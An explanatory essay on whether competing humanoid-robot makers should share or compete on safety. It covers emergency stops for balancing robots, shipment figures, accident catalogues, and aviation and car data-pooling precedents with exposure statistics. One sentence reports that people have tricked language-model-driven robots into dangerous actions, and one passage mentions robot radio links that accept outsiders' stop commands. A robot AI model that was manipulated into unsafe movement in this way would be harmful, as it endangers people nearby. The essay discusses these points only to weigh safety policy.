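# Should competing robotics labs share their safety practices or compete on safety?

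## How mobile robots injure people, and what their makers could share

A humanoid robot has roughly human proportions, with a torso, two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, and can work in spaces designed for people. Until recently, most humanoids belonged to research laboratories. Companies now ship them by the thousand to factories, shops, theme parks and universities, along with four-legged robots that use much of the same technology. These companies compete for customers and investors, but their robots pose many of the same dangers, since a robot that falls on a worker does much the same damage whichever company made it.

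Each company must therefore decide whether to share what it learns. It can tell its rivals which failures it has seen, how hard a robot hand may press on a person, and how it tested its emergency stop, or it can keep this knowledge to itself and advertise its robot as safer. A *robotics lab* here means any company or corporate research group that develops robots or the AI models that control them. A *safety practice* is anything such a lab knows or does to prevent harm.

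### Stopping a machine that has to balance

Engineers wrote most of the existing safety rules for conventional industrial arms, which are bolted to the floor behind a fence and repeat a programmed path. When a worker opens the gate, a switch cuts the power and brakes hold the arm in place. The arm then needs no electricity or software to remain harmless. Engineers call this immediate removal of power a Category 0 stop, and they can quantify its reliability. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a reference design from their employer, Siemens, in which two monitored switches cut the power with about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours.

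A walking humanoid weighs tens of kilograms and carries much of that weight high up. If a 60-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram box dropped from nearly five metres. Because the robot moves around, people cannot learn one danger zone and stay out of it. A two-legged humanoid is also a *dynamically stable robot*, meaning that it must keep actively balancing. It may fall if someone cuts its power with an emergency stop, even though the same action makes a robot arm safe.

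Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". Cutting the power makes the arm safe, but the humanoid is safe only while its balancing software keeps working. To find out where the established methods fail, they put a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid popular with researchers, in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres and had it carry cubes between two workstations. A light curtain covered the open side. When something broke the beam, a safety-rated controller sent a radio message, and the robot's own software stopped it while keeping it upright. The team could assess everything up to the radio message with ordinary safety engineering. They could time the robot's stop but had no way to certify it.

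The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and the whole chain about 1.1 seconds at worst. A standard formula turns that time into a distance:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard, K is the speed at which a person might approach (1.6 metres per second for someone walking), T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far a body part can pass through the curtain before the sensor detects it. With T at 1.1 seconds, K × T alone is 1.76 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The formula also assumes that the hazard is stationary, but the robot can walk towards the curtain, so the team restricted its route and speed.

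The timing of the stop request also matters. A robot with both feet on the ground can halt quickly, but one in mid-step has to put its other foot down first, and if the software brakes too hard it can cause the fall it was supposed to prevent. In 12 trials the team cut the robot's communications, using four different methods, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes in 12 trials are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of around one in five, whereas the failure rate of the factory arm's switches is measured in billionths.

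*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines which states a humanoid can stop from safely. A state *x* is the position and speed of every joint when the emergency stop triggers and a fallback controller takes over. V(*x*) is the probability that the robot then reaches a stable stance within a time limit, without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or overextending a joint. A state counts as stoppable if V(*x*) is at least some threshold α, which the operator can raise for more caution. Nobody can compute V exactly for a machine this complicated, so the team simulated stops from many states and trained a neural network to predict the outcome, with extra simulations near the boundary where stops begin to fail. On a real G1, the network could then trigger the stop before the robot entered a state from which it couldn't stop safely. V is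 specific to one robot with one fallback controller, so a rival could use the method but would have to estimate V for its own robot and controller.

*Built for the Real World* recounts how Agility Robotics, an American company, learned this in the field as it changed the emergency stop on its humanoid, Digit. The third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over when it lost contact with the controller. The next version had an onboard safety computer and could come to a controlled stop before the power went off. Even so, Agility says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. It intends the fifth generation to be the first to share a floor with people, at a distance and without a fence.

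In 2025 Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade show that the industry was "silent with regards to safety" and lacked even a basic emergency stop (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise said no humanoid could safely work in the same space as people, even without touching the same objects. Wheeled warehouse robots had partly solved this problem by keeping their distance and stopping when someone came close, but humanoids can't rely on that rule because their purpose is to go and touch things.

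Software adds a further difficulty because many new robots run partly on learned models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements that no engineer specified in advance. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide off and break. The paper also notes that models trained in simulation often behave incorrectly in the real world, and that people have got robots driven by language models to take dangerous actions by using the same kinds of trick that work on chatbots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, describes how one such error leads to others. A robot that misidentifies an object then reasons badly about it, plans badly and moves badly, and a stop button can halt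 the movement but can't correct the earlier errors.

The best available catalogue of accidents involving mobile robots is a makeshift one. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 events from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos, and sorts them into 12 types. Falls onto a person were the most common (18 events), followed by blows from an arm or torso (15), movements caused by a perception error (13) and hands crushed or pinched during a handover (12). Six events involved a botched stop or restart. In about 73% of the accidents, at least two warning signs, such as a small slip of the foot and a sudden lurch of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which is barely longer than a G1 needs to stop.

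Wen's percentages reflect what researchers publish and what people film, so they don't measure how likely a fall is in a day's work. None of the five robots Wen names is from the companies that ship the most robots.

### Who makes the robots, and how many

Most humanoids come from a handful of Chinese companies. The latest figures are from a December release by the market research firm Counterpoint Research, which the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ summarized in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 since January. Agibot had 28.8% of the quarter's shipments, Unitree 26.1%, UBTECH 19.8%, Booster Robotics 5.3% and Galbot 5%.

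The makers' market positions are not settled. In August Counterpoint Research (2026) had credited Agibot with 9,700 of the about 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year, a share of over 43%. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* presents the later figure as a fall, but only Agibot's share fell. The company still shipped about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, close to its earlier pace, while UBTECH's share rose from under 5% to almost 20%. Companies whose positions can change this quickly have reason to be careful about what they tell each other.

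American makers are well known but ship relatively few humanoids. They include Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Apptronik, Agility and Figure AI, whose former head of product safety sued it in 2025. Omdia, another research firm, counted more than 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported from Omdia's figures that Agibot and Unitree had each shipped over 5,000, while Figure and Tesla had each shipped a few hundred or fewer. An agreement among American labs alone would therefore cover a small part of the robots that people meet.

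Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates of 22,000 from Counterpoint and 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, along with a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reported nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. The highest of these figures exceeds the lowest by more than half. An accident count means little without *exposure data*, the hours or miles of operation needed to turn the count into a rate. Outsiders don't know how many humanoids are in use, let alone how many hours they run, and only the makers and their customers could provide those figures.

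The risk of injury also depends on where the robots are used. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, performances, research and the collection of training data. Roughly 19% went to service and guidance work, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. So fewer than one humanoid in five went to the kind of site that normally has fences, trained staff and a safety officer. ПРАЙМ reports that by the third quarter the growth was coming from service uses, with clear progress in shops, theme parks and public transport, where the people nearby have had no training.

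### Six things a lab could share

"Safety practice" is too broad a term to debate as a whole. A lab that publishes the force at which a robot hand bruises skin gives away something very different from one that publishes its balancing software. It helps to consider six kinds of safety practice separately.

A *hazard finding* is the knowledge that something goes wrong and why, such as Agility's discovery that Digit fell when it lost contact with its external controller. An *injury limit* is the force, pressure or speed above which contact harms a person, so it depends more on human bodies than on robots. A *test method* is a procedure that anyone can repeat, and a *benchmark* is a test method specified closely enough to give comparable scores for different robots or models. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots that run on AI, recommends that testers report emergency-stop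 failures separately and distinguish the outcomes they observed from the worst cases they only project.

*Incident records* cover accidents and *near misses*, events that could have caused injury but did not. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes how several safety-critical industries have long kept databases of both. Robotics has no comparable database for humanoids, which is probably why Wen had to watch online videos. *Designs and patents* cover safeguards such as the fallback controller, the padding, and the sensor layout. A patent publishes a design but lets its owner forbid others to use it.

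The sixth is the *security weakness*, a flaw through which an outsider could interfere with a robot. Ordinary software has a public catalogue of these flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, and robots have a smaller one, the Robot Vulnerability Database. Telling the maker about a flaw does not ensure that it is fixed quickly. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity (2025)* used the database to compare three manufacturers and found that two of them, Mobile Industrial Robots and Universal Robots, had left known flaws open for more than a year. Researchers have paid less attention to security weaknesses than to falls and collisions. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

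Suppose a two-legged robot is carrying a bin across a warehouse when its foot slips on a wet patch. A worker a metre away sees it lurch and hits the emergency stop. The signal arrives mid-step, so the robot freezes instead of putting its foot down and crashes to the floor beside the worker, who is unhurt. While investigating, the maker's engineers notice that an outsider could have triggered the same stop by radio. The maker could disclose something under each of the six headings.

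| Kind of practice | What the maker could disclose | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard finding | A stop request in mid-step on a slippery floor can topple the robot | A check to run on its own robot, and a fault to mention to the maker's customers |
| Injury limit | The force of impact at which a falling robot of this weight would break a bone | A fact about bones, and very little about the maker |
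| Test method | How to reproduce the slip: floor surface, walking speed, moment of the stop | How the maker tests, and which conditions worry it |
| Incident record | Date, site, task, software version, sensor readings, hours the fleet had run | How often the robot fails, who buys it and how much they use it |
| Design | The new controller, which finishes the step before it halts | Months of engineering, ready to copy |
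| Security weakness | The radio link accepts a stop command from outsiders | A flaw to look for at home, and one that still works on the maker's unrepaired robots |

A maker loses almost nothing by sharing the injury limit, but it may lose its advantage over rivals by sharing the controller. Sharing the incident record can hurt its reputation, because a maker that reports 40 falls looks worse than one that reports none, even if its robots ran a hundred times as long. Publishing the fleet's operating hours would correct that impression, but rivals could also use them to judge how its business is going.

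Economists would call safety knowledge that labs share either a public good or a club good, depending on who has access to it. A *public good* is something that people can use without using it up, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published injury limit is an example, because any lab can design to it without leaving less for others. A *club good* is something that members share freely among themselves and withhold from everyone else, as a group of labs might do with incident records that only contributors may read. The same information can also change from one to the other. Knowledge of a security weakness may start as a club good, shared between the maker and other labs with the same radio module, and become a public good once the repairs are done.

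### The case for sharing

The argument that labs should share has four premises:

1. What one lab learns about safety applies to its rivals' robots.
2. Left alone, labs share too little of what they learn.
3. One lab's accident costs the others.
4. Labs can organise sharing without diluting standards, suppressing competition or spreading dangerous knowledge.

The first premise rests on simple physics. Every two-legged robot has to deal with gravity, wet floors and being in the middle of a step, and the people beside it have the same kind of bones whichever lab built it. The premise doesn't require the robots to be alike in every way. It is most plausible for injury limits and for hazards that come from having legs, and harder to accept when the fault lies in a model that one lab trained on its own data.

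The second premise follows from the idea of a public good. Suppose that publishing the mid-step fault would cost its maker $1 million in lawyers' fees, embarrassment and lost sales, and would save each of nine rivals $300,000 in accidents. The industry would come out $1.7 million ahead, but the maker has to decide whether to publish and would lose $1 million, so it keeps quiet. Each of the nine rivals reasons the same way about its own discoveries. A lab may also *free ride*, benefiting from what others contribute while contributing nothing. The more labs do this, the less reason any lab has to share its findings first.

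The third premise appeals to self-interest. *Shared reputation* is the public's habit of judging a whole industry by the conduct of one member. If a robot injures a child at a theme park, buyers, insurers and legislators may turn against humanoids in general, harming careful makers as well as the careless one. Agility seems to have this in mind when it writes that companies whose robots bump into or strike people in demonstrations "have not prioritized their safety architectures". It would have little need to say this if viewers could already tell one maker from another.

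The fourth and last premise is that good organisation can deal with the risks of sharing. A committee of rivals might agree on a weak rule. Managers who meet to discuss falls might also discuss prices, or come to an understanding that nobody will embarrass the rest by being much safer. A published security flaw helps attackers as well as engineers. Ways to deal with these risks might include having an independent body remove names from incident reports, or having labs withhold the details of a flaw until the repairs are released.

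Several people in and around robotics have argued for sharing safety practices. Agility calls it "essential" to build safety requirements as consensus standards instead of "siloed-off corporate best practices". A *consensus standard* is a technical document that a committee of companies and experts agrees on, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Agility also acts on this view with a direct competitor, Boston Dynamics. Tech Briefs reported that people from the two companies and a trade association led the US delegation working on an international standard for balancing robots. In the talk *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, a director of the standards body ASTM International, ranks stability as the first safety concern with humanoids. Prather wants some standards bodies to define how to measure stability and others to set out how a robot should behave when it starts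 to lose its balance.

In academia, Perlo and colleagues go further, calling on governments as well as labs to act. They want mandatory testing and certification, more money for safety research, and industry-led standards to give some clarity until slower legislation arrives. All these proposals centre on rules and tests, and they hardly mention the new controller from the warehouse, which is what a rival would most like to have.

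### The case for competing

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Buyers can recognise the safer robot and will pay for it.
2. Labs invest in safety because they keep the returns.
3. Common rules settle at what the least willing member accepts, or freeze early designs.

If these conditions hold, labs do better to make safety a reason for buyers to choose their robots over a rival's, and the public gets safer robots as a result.

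The first premise holds only if buyers can judge a robot's safety before they buy it. A warehouse operator can ask to see the emergency stop work, consult an insurer, or insist on *third-party certification*, in which an independent body checks that a product or company meets a standard. A family buying a household robot has fewer ways to check. Buyers must also care enough about safety to pay for it, and the buyer is often not the person standing next to the machine.

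The second premise, like its counterpart on the other side, starts from the fact that a lab can't keep the whole benefit of something it gives away. Advocates of sharing infer that labs will give away too little, while advocates of competing worry that labs may do less of the work in the first place. If the warehouse robot's maker knows that it must hand its new controller to nine rivals, it may spend less on development, which would leave less to share.

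The third premise contains two complaints about committees, that they set weak rules and that their rules don't suit later machines. When a rule needs broad agreement, a lab whose robot takes a full second to stop will not vote for a half-second limit, and the others may settle for what that lab will accept. Emergency-stop rules illustrate the second complaint. They suit machines that are safe without power, but a humanoid that followed a Category 0 requirement to the letter would fall over. If a committee wrote detailed rules around the two-legged robots of 2026, those rules could fit later robots just as badly. Prather shows some awareness of this danger in the talk, proposing to classify humanoids by what they can do and where they work instead of by how they look.

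Agility has made the commercial argument more openly than most. Under the heading "Safety as strategy", it writes that "every safety milestone we achieve is a door that opens for us", first to factory floors without fences, then to shops and hospitals, and eventually to homes, with a much larger market at each step. It expects those markets to go to the companies that build the safety foundation rather than to whoever is moving fastest today. Wise made the same point in 2025, saying that humanoids would spread quickly into new markets only once they could work safely around people. No humanoids that could do so were for sale at the time.

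Agility therefore both cooperates and competes on safety. Its argument supports the first two premises for competing, but it goes against the third by helping to lead the committees. Its engineers spend time on the common rules, and the company counts on Digit's own safety system to open the next market.

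## Whether pooled accident and near-miss data make rivals' machines safer

The case for sharing rests on the premise that one lab's safety lessons apply to its rivals' robots. Humanoid robots haven't been at work long enough to test this, but airlines have pooled near-miss data for decades, and researchers have studied whether airlines learn from one another. Carmakers and self-driving companies started pooling data later and have run into some of the problems that robot makers can expect.

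### How airlines pool their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the investigation revealed how little the parties in aviation told each other, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme in response.

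The programme began in April 1975, and that August the FAA agreed that NASA would run it. The FAA expected people to report more if their reports went to someone other than the regulator. Under the FAA's guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, mechanics or anyone else can send NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did. NASA first checks for crimes and accidents, which it reports to the authorities with the names attached. For all other reports, it stamps the strip of the form that carries the sender's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its staff then delete anything else that could identify the people involved, alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publish what they learn.

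The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, showed no lack of competence, had no violation on record in the previous five years and sent the report within ten days. The stamped strip proves the date of the report. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

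This protects individuals, but a company that shares its records has other worries, such as losing customers. A newer programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), addresses these by hiding which airline the data came from. Airlines send their safety data to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation contracted by the FAA, which combines it with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures. Four airlines joined in 2007. Fifteen years later there were 46, covering over 99% of US airline operations, according to McCollum in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

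ASIAS's first study shows how pooling data can help. Pilots were getting cockpit warnings about mountains they were in no danger of hitting, and such false alarms are dangerous because pilots may learn to ignore real warnings. MITRE's analysts found the cause by combining several sources of data, and by ASIAS's own account the findings led to three industry-wide safety measures. Since 2010 each airline has also been able to compare its record with an anonymous industry norm. The detailed data are a club good, meaning that only members can use them.

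A MITRE manager told Business Aviation Insider (2021) that the smaller an operator is, the more it gets out of ASIAS. The business aviation association NBAA says this is because many operators don't fly enough to understand their risks from their own data. Most humanoid makers also have too little data of their own to understand their risks.

Neither NASA nor MITRE can change how an airline flies. For large airlines, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which government and industry founded in 1997, does that work. Its members study the causes of accidents and agree on voluntary changes to training, procedures and equipment. But according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, FAA inspectors check that airlines have considered the risks CAST and ASIAS identify, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't.

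The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. MITRE's programme manager credits CAST, whereas NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, attributes the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that a passenger's risk of dying has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. That trend would have cut the risk by about 50% between 1998 and 2008, rather than 83%. CAST may well explain part of the difference. It is hard to say how much, because every large US airline was subject to the same changes, and because fatal crashes are so rare that one more or one fewer can change the figure substantially.

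### Whether airlines learn from one another

Two statistical studies come closer to testing the premise, since they compare airlines with each other or with their own past records. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan examined 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents from 1983 to 1997. They calculated each airline's yearly accident and incident rate per 100,000 departures and asked what made it fall, allowing for the airline's size, age, profits and the severity of its earlier accidents.

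Airlines learned from their own accidents and incidents, and learned more when the causes varied. The researchers sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error or poor maintenance, and measured how widely an airline's recent accidents and incidents were spread across them. An increase of one standard deviation in that spread was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4. One airline executive told the researchers about two accidents that seemed unrelated. A pilot had taken off without removing ice from the plane, and a mechanic had forgotten to put the covers back on an engine drive. Both had been hurrying because the company prized punctual departures. The airline might never have noticed this shared cause if the accidents had been identical.

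The results on learning from other airlines were less encouraging. Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the total miles all airlines had flown. As that total grew, accident rates fell at airlines with many types of aircraft, but not at those with only one or a few. A humanoid maker with a single model looks more like the second group. But the comparison is rough, because total miles rise every year while technology improves and regulation tightens. The airlines with varied fleets may have benefited more from those changes than from their rivals' lessons.

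Even two airlines flying the same aircraft may not learn the same lesson. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that in 1995 British Airways recommended changes to a water deflector on the Concorde. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that Air France had never made the changes.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested more directly whether airlines learn from each other. They tracked individual US airlines from 1990 to 2007, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as their routes, would not distort the result. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. This is the best statistical evidence for the premise, but it concerns accidents, which US government investigators examine and report on publicly, so the airlines didn't have to rely on competitors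 to disclose what went wrong.

Airlines learned less from near misses, improving only after those in which the danger was plain. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), a university's summary of the study, which covered 64 airlines, gives fires and ice on the wings as examples of dangers they heeded. They paid less attention to faulty cockpit displays, false alarms, or a plane that rolled when it should have been standing still. In a second summary, Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen suggests that people tend to count a near miss as a success. The researchers' example is a Southwest Airlines flight that came in too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, in 2000. Landings of that kind had worked before, but this plane ran off the runway, went through a metal fence and stopped near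 a petrol station.

Many robot near misses look harmless. Wen found that small slips and lurches came just before most of the accidents in his catalogue, yet someone who sees a humanoid stumble and recover may be impressed by its balance. Labs have an advantage over the airlines of the 1990s because a robot's joint sensors can record every stumble, whether or not anyone thinks it worth reporting, but someone still has to decide that a recovered stumble matters.

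### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. By then the United States had been collecting near-miss reports for half a century, and several of its databases contained evidence of this danger.

After the accident, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) adds that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year. Their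 reports mentioned problems that investigators later found in the accident, such as helicopters flying above their permitted altitude.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the chairwoman's presentation of the board's analysis to Congress, explains why so many warnings had so little effect. ASIAS could obtain the position data that showed the close encounters but did not actively monitor the data. The airline, PSA, belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see those data. The army did not take part in ASIAS. Helicopters regularly set off collision alarms in airliners' cockpits, and most helicopter operators didn't know it. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

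The FAA could see more of the data than anyone else and did little with it. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automatic system sent FAA reviewers 874 reports of possible conflicts around the airport, and they classified none as a near collision. After a helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, a group of controllers in the airport's tower proposed moving or closing the helicopter route beside the airport, and they repeated the proposal in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on pilots' charts, but it refused, saying that "hotspots" was a term for movements on the ground.

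Both sides of the sharing debate can cite this case. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing among the contributing factors, but it puts the FAA's own failures first, including the placement of the route and the failure to act on advice. Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data "any time", according to FlightGlobal. The close calls did give warning of the collision, so the case doesn't count against collecting such data, but it suggests that pooling does little good unless someone has both the duty and the power to act on the data.

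A pool open only to robot makers would leave out the warehouses, shops and theme parks that decide where robots walk and who stands beside them. Like the helicopter operators, these businesses would be contributing to a hazard they had never heard about. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. A robot pool would need an equivalent definition, since one lab may record a fall whenever a robot's hand touches the floor, while another counts only falls that leave the robot lying flat.

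### Cars, crashes and missing miles

Carmakers have shown that direct competitors can pool data if a neutral party holds it. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and a group of carmakers formed the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) and chose MITRE to run it. The carmakers tell MITRE which safety features each vehicle has, and MITRE matches this with police records of crashes. In the partnership's 2022 study of about 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers, vehicles with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as those without. A single carmaker would have needed much longer to collect data on enough crashes for a precise answer. PARTS publishes combined results, so carmakers can learn that a type of safeguard works without customers learning which carmaker's version works best.

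Self-driving companies have been harder to persuade. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation asked them to share data on dangerous incidents, with airlines as the model. "People don't have to make the mistakes their neighbor made," an official told reporters, according to Carrier Management. The request was voluntary, and lawyers predicted that companies would guard data they considered valuable. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue that companies should have to share this data while they test on public roads. In their view, a dangerous road situation is dangerous for any self-driving car that meets it, so a company that doesn't report one makes its rivals' tests riskier for the public. But how a car responds depends on its own software, so a warning may help one company prevent a crash without giving another any new information.

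Since 2021, a Standing General Order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and NHTSA publishes the reports. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. In April, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body that insurers fund, also complained to NHTSA about duplicate records with conflicting details and companies blacking out entire descriptions of crashes. It asked NHTSA to require standard monthly mileage figures from every fleet, by location.

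Three months later the institute published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares self-driving cars with human drivers and shows how much depends on mileage. People often don't report minor crashes, while self-driving companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The team therefore read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 with the automation switched on, about 22% qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars accounted for 89, Cruise's for 50, Zoox's for 10 and other companies' for 10.

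Without mileage, these counts don't show which company's cars are safest. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and the others don't, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 of their crashes over about 50 million miles without a human at the wheel. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

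The result is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but the study didn't examine whether self-driving companies learn from each other's crashes. Repeating the study also takes a lot of work, and Teoh and colleagues write that reading every description by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Waymo told Axios, in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, that it supports fuller reporting. The industry's association has proposed a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled in Congress.

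### What robot makers have to report

The US has no equivalent of the crash-reporting order for robot makers, but general workplace and product rules capture some accidents. An employer must tell the workplace safety regulator about a death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a worker's admission to hospital within 24 hours. The employer may know little about the robot's software and does not have to say how many hours the robot had run. The rule covers only employees, so it does not apply to an injured theme park visitor.

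Product safety law fills part of that gap. The United States requires companies that make or sell consumer products to report defects that could create a substantial risk of injury. Since December 2024, the European Union has required makers of consumer products to report accidents that cause death or serious harm. These rules will matter more as robots enter homes.

None of them would have recorded the warehouse robot's fall in mid-step, because it hurt nobody and didn't happen in a home. The maker or the customer might have logged it, but no outside body would have learned of it. Robotics therefore depends on catalogues like Wen's, which have neither confidential reports like those people send to NASA nor mileage figures like those Waymo publishes.

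### How many hours it takes to show that a robot is safe

Exposure data matter even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a standard allowed no more than one severe injury per million hours of operation, and a lab wanted to show that its robots met this limit. If injuries happen at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of getting through *n* hours without one is

P(no injuries) = e^(−*rn*)

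A clean record makes high rates of severe injury implausible, but it can't prove that the rate is zero. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the rate that would give only a 5% chance of a clean record. At a rate of *r* severe injuries per hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. To get the limit down to one per million hours, a lab needs about 3 million hours without a severe injury.

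A lab with 100 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years to accumulate 3 million hours. Ten such labs pooling their data would need nine months. If an injury occurs, more hours are needed to rule out higher injury rates. One injury raises the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million, and two raise it to about 6.3 million.

| Severe injuries so far | Hours needed to show a rate below one per million | One lab, 100 robots | Ten such labs together |
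|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million | 7.5 years | 9 months |
| One | 4.7 million | 12 years | 14 months |
| Two | 6.3 million | 16 years | 19 months |

Seven and a half years is too long to be useful. Agility is already planning the fifth generation of Digit, and hours logged with an old body or balancing controller may not count for a new one. A lab working alone might replace every version before it finished testing it. Even an excellent robot could fail the test. A robot with a true rate of one injury per ten million hours, ten times better than the limit, would still have about a 26% chance of injuring someone within the first 3 million hours.

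The largest makers need partners less. Counterpoint's figures imply that Agibot shipped about 14,300 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. If each ran for only 1,000 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate 3 million hours in under three months. Pooling therefore helps labs with small fleets the most, while the companies whose data would be most useful to others have the least to gain. Large airlines are in the same position, but they joined data pools anyway.

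Near misses are much more common than injuries, so labs can learn from them sooner. If a robot fell once every 1,000 hours, a lab with 100 robots would record about 400 falls a year, enough to detect whether a new controller had reduced falls by a fifth. Detecting the same change from severe injuries would take decades. But fewer falls mean fewer injuries only if the controller prevents the kinds of falls that hurt people. A controller that prevents stumbles in empty aisles but not falls during handovers would lower the count without making anyone much safer.

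### How alike the robots must be

The pooling calculation assumes that all ten labs' robots have the same injury rate. If they don't, the average rate can be low even when one lab's model is dangerous. After nine months without an injury, the ten labs have 3 million hours combined, but only 300,000 each. By the 3/*n* rule, each lab's own record rules out only rates above ten per million hours, which is ten times the limit.

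Suppose nine of the labs make robots that never injure anyone, while the tenth lab's robots cause five severe injuries per million hours. The average across the ten labs is half an injury per million hours, well within the limit. Over the nine months, the tenth lab's robots would cause 1.5 injuries on average, with a 22% chance of causing none. All ten labs would then pass on the pooled data, including the one whose robots are five times as dangerous as the standard allows.

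Accident rates can differ this much between companies. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, the biggest airlines had 1.18 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, while medium-sized regional airlines had 8.78, more than seven times as many. An industry-wide average would have misled passengers of both. Rates can also vary between cities for one company's vehicles. Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, though the sample was small.

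Statisticians have a compromise between relying on the average and ignoring it, which they call partial pooling. A simple version estimates a lab's injury rate as

rate = (*x* + *mh*) / (*t* + *h*)

Here *x* is the lab's own number of injuries, *t* its own hours, and *m* the average rate of the other labs. The weight *h* is the number of hours of the lab's own experience that the average counts for. It is large when the labs' records are similar and small when they differ. A lab with one injury in 400,000 hours has a rate of 2.5 per million on its own record, in an industry that averages 0.5. Whether its estimated rate is within the limit depends on how similar the labs' robots are. If they are similar and *h* is 2 million hours, the estimate is about 0.8 per million, within the limit. If they differ widely and *h* is only 100,000 hours, the estimate is 2.1, more than twice the limit.

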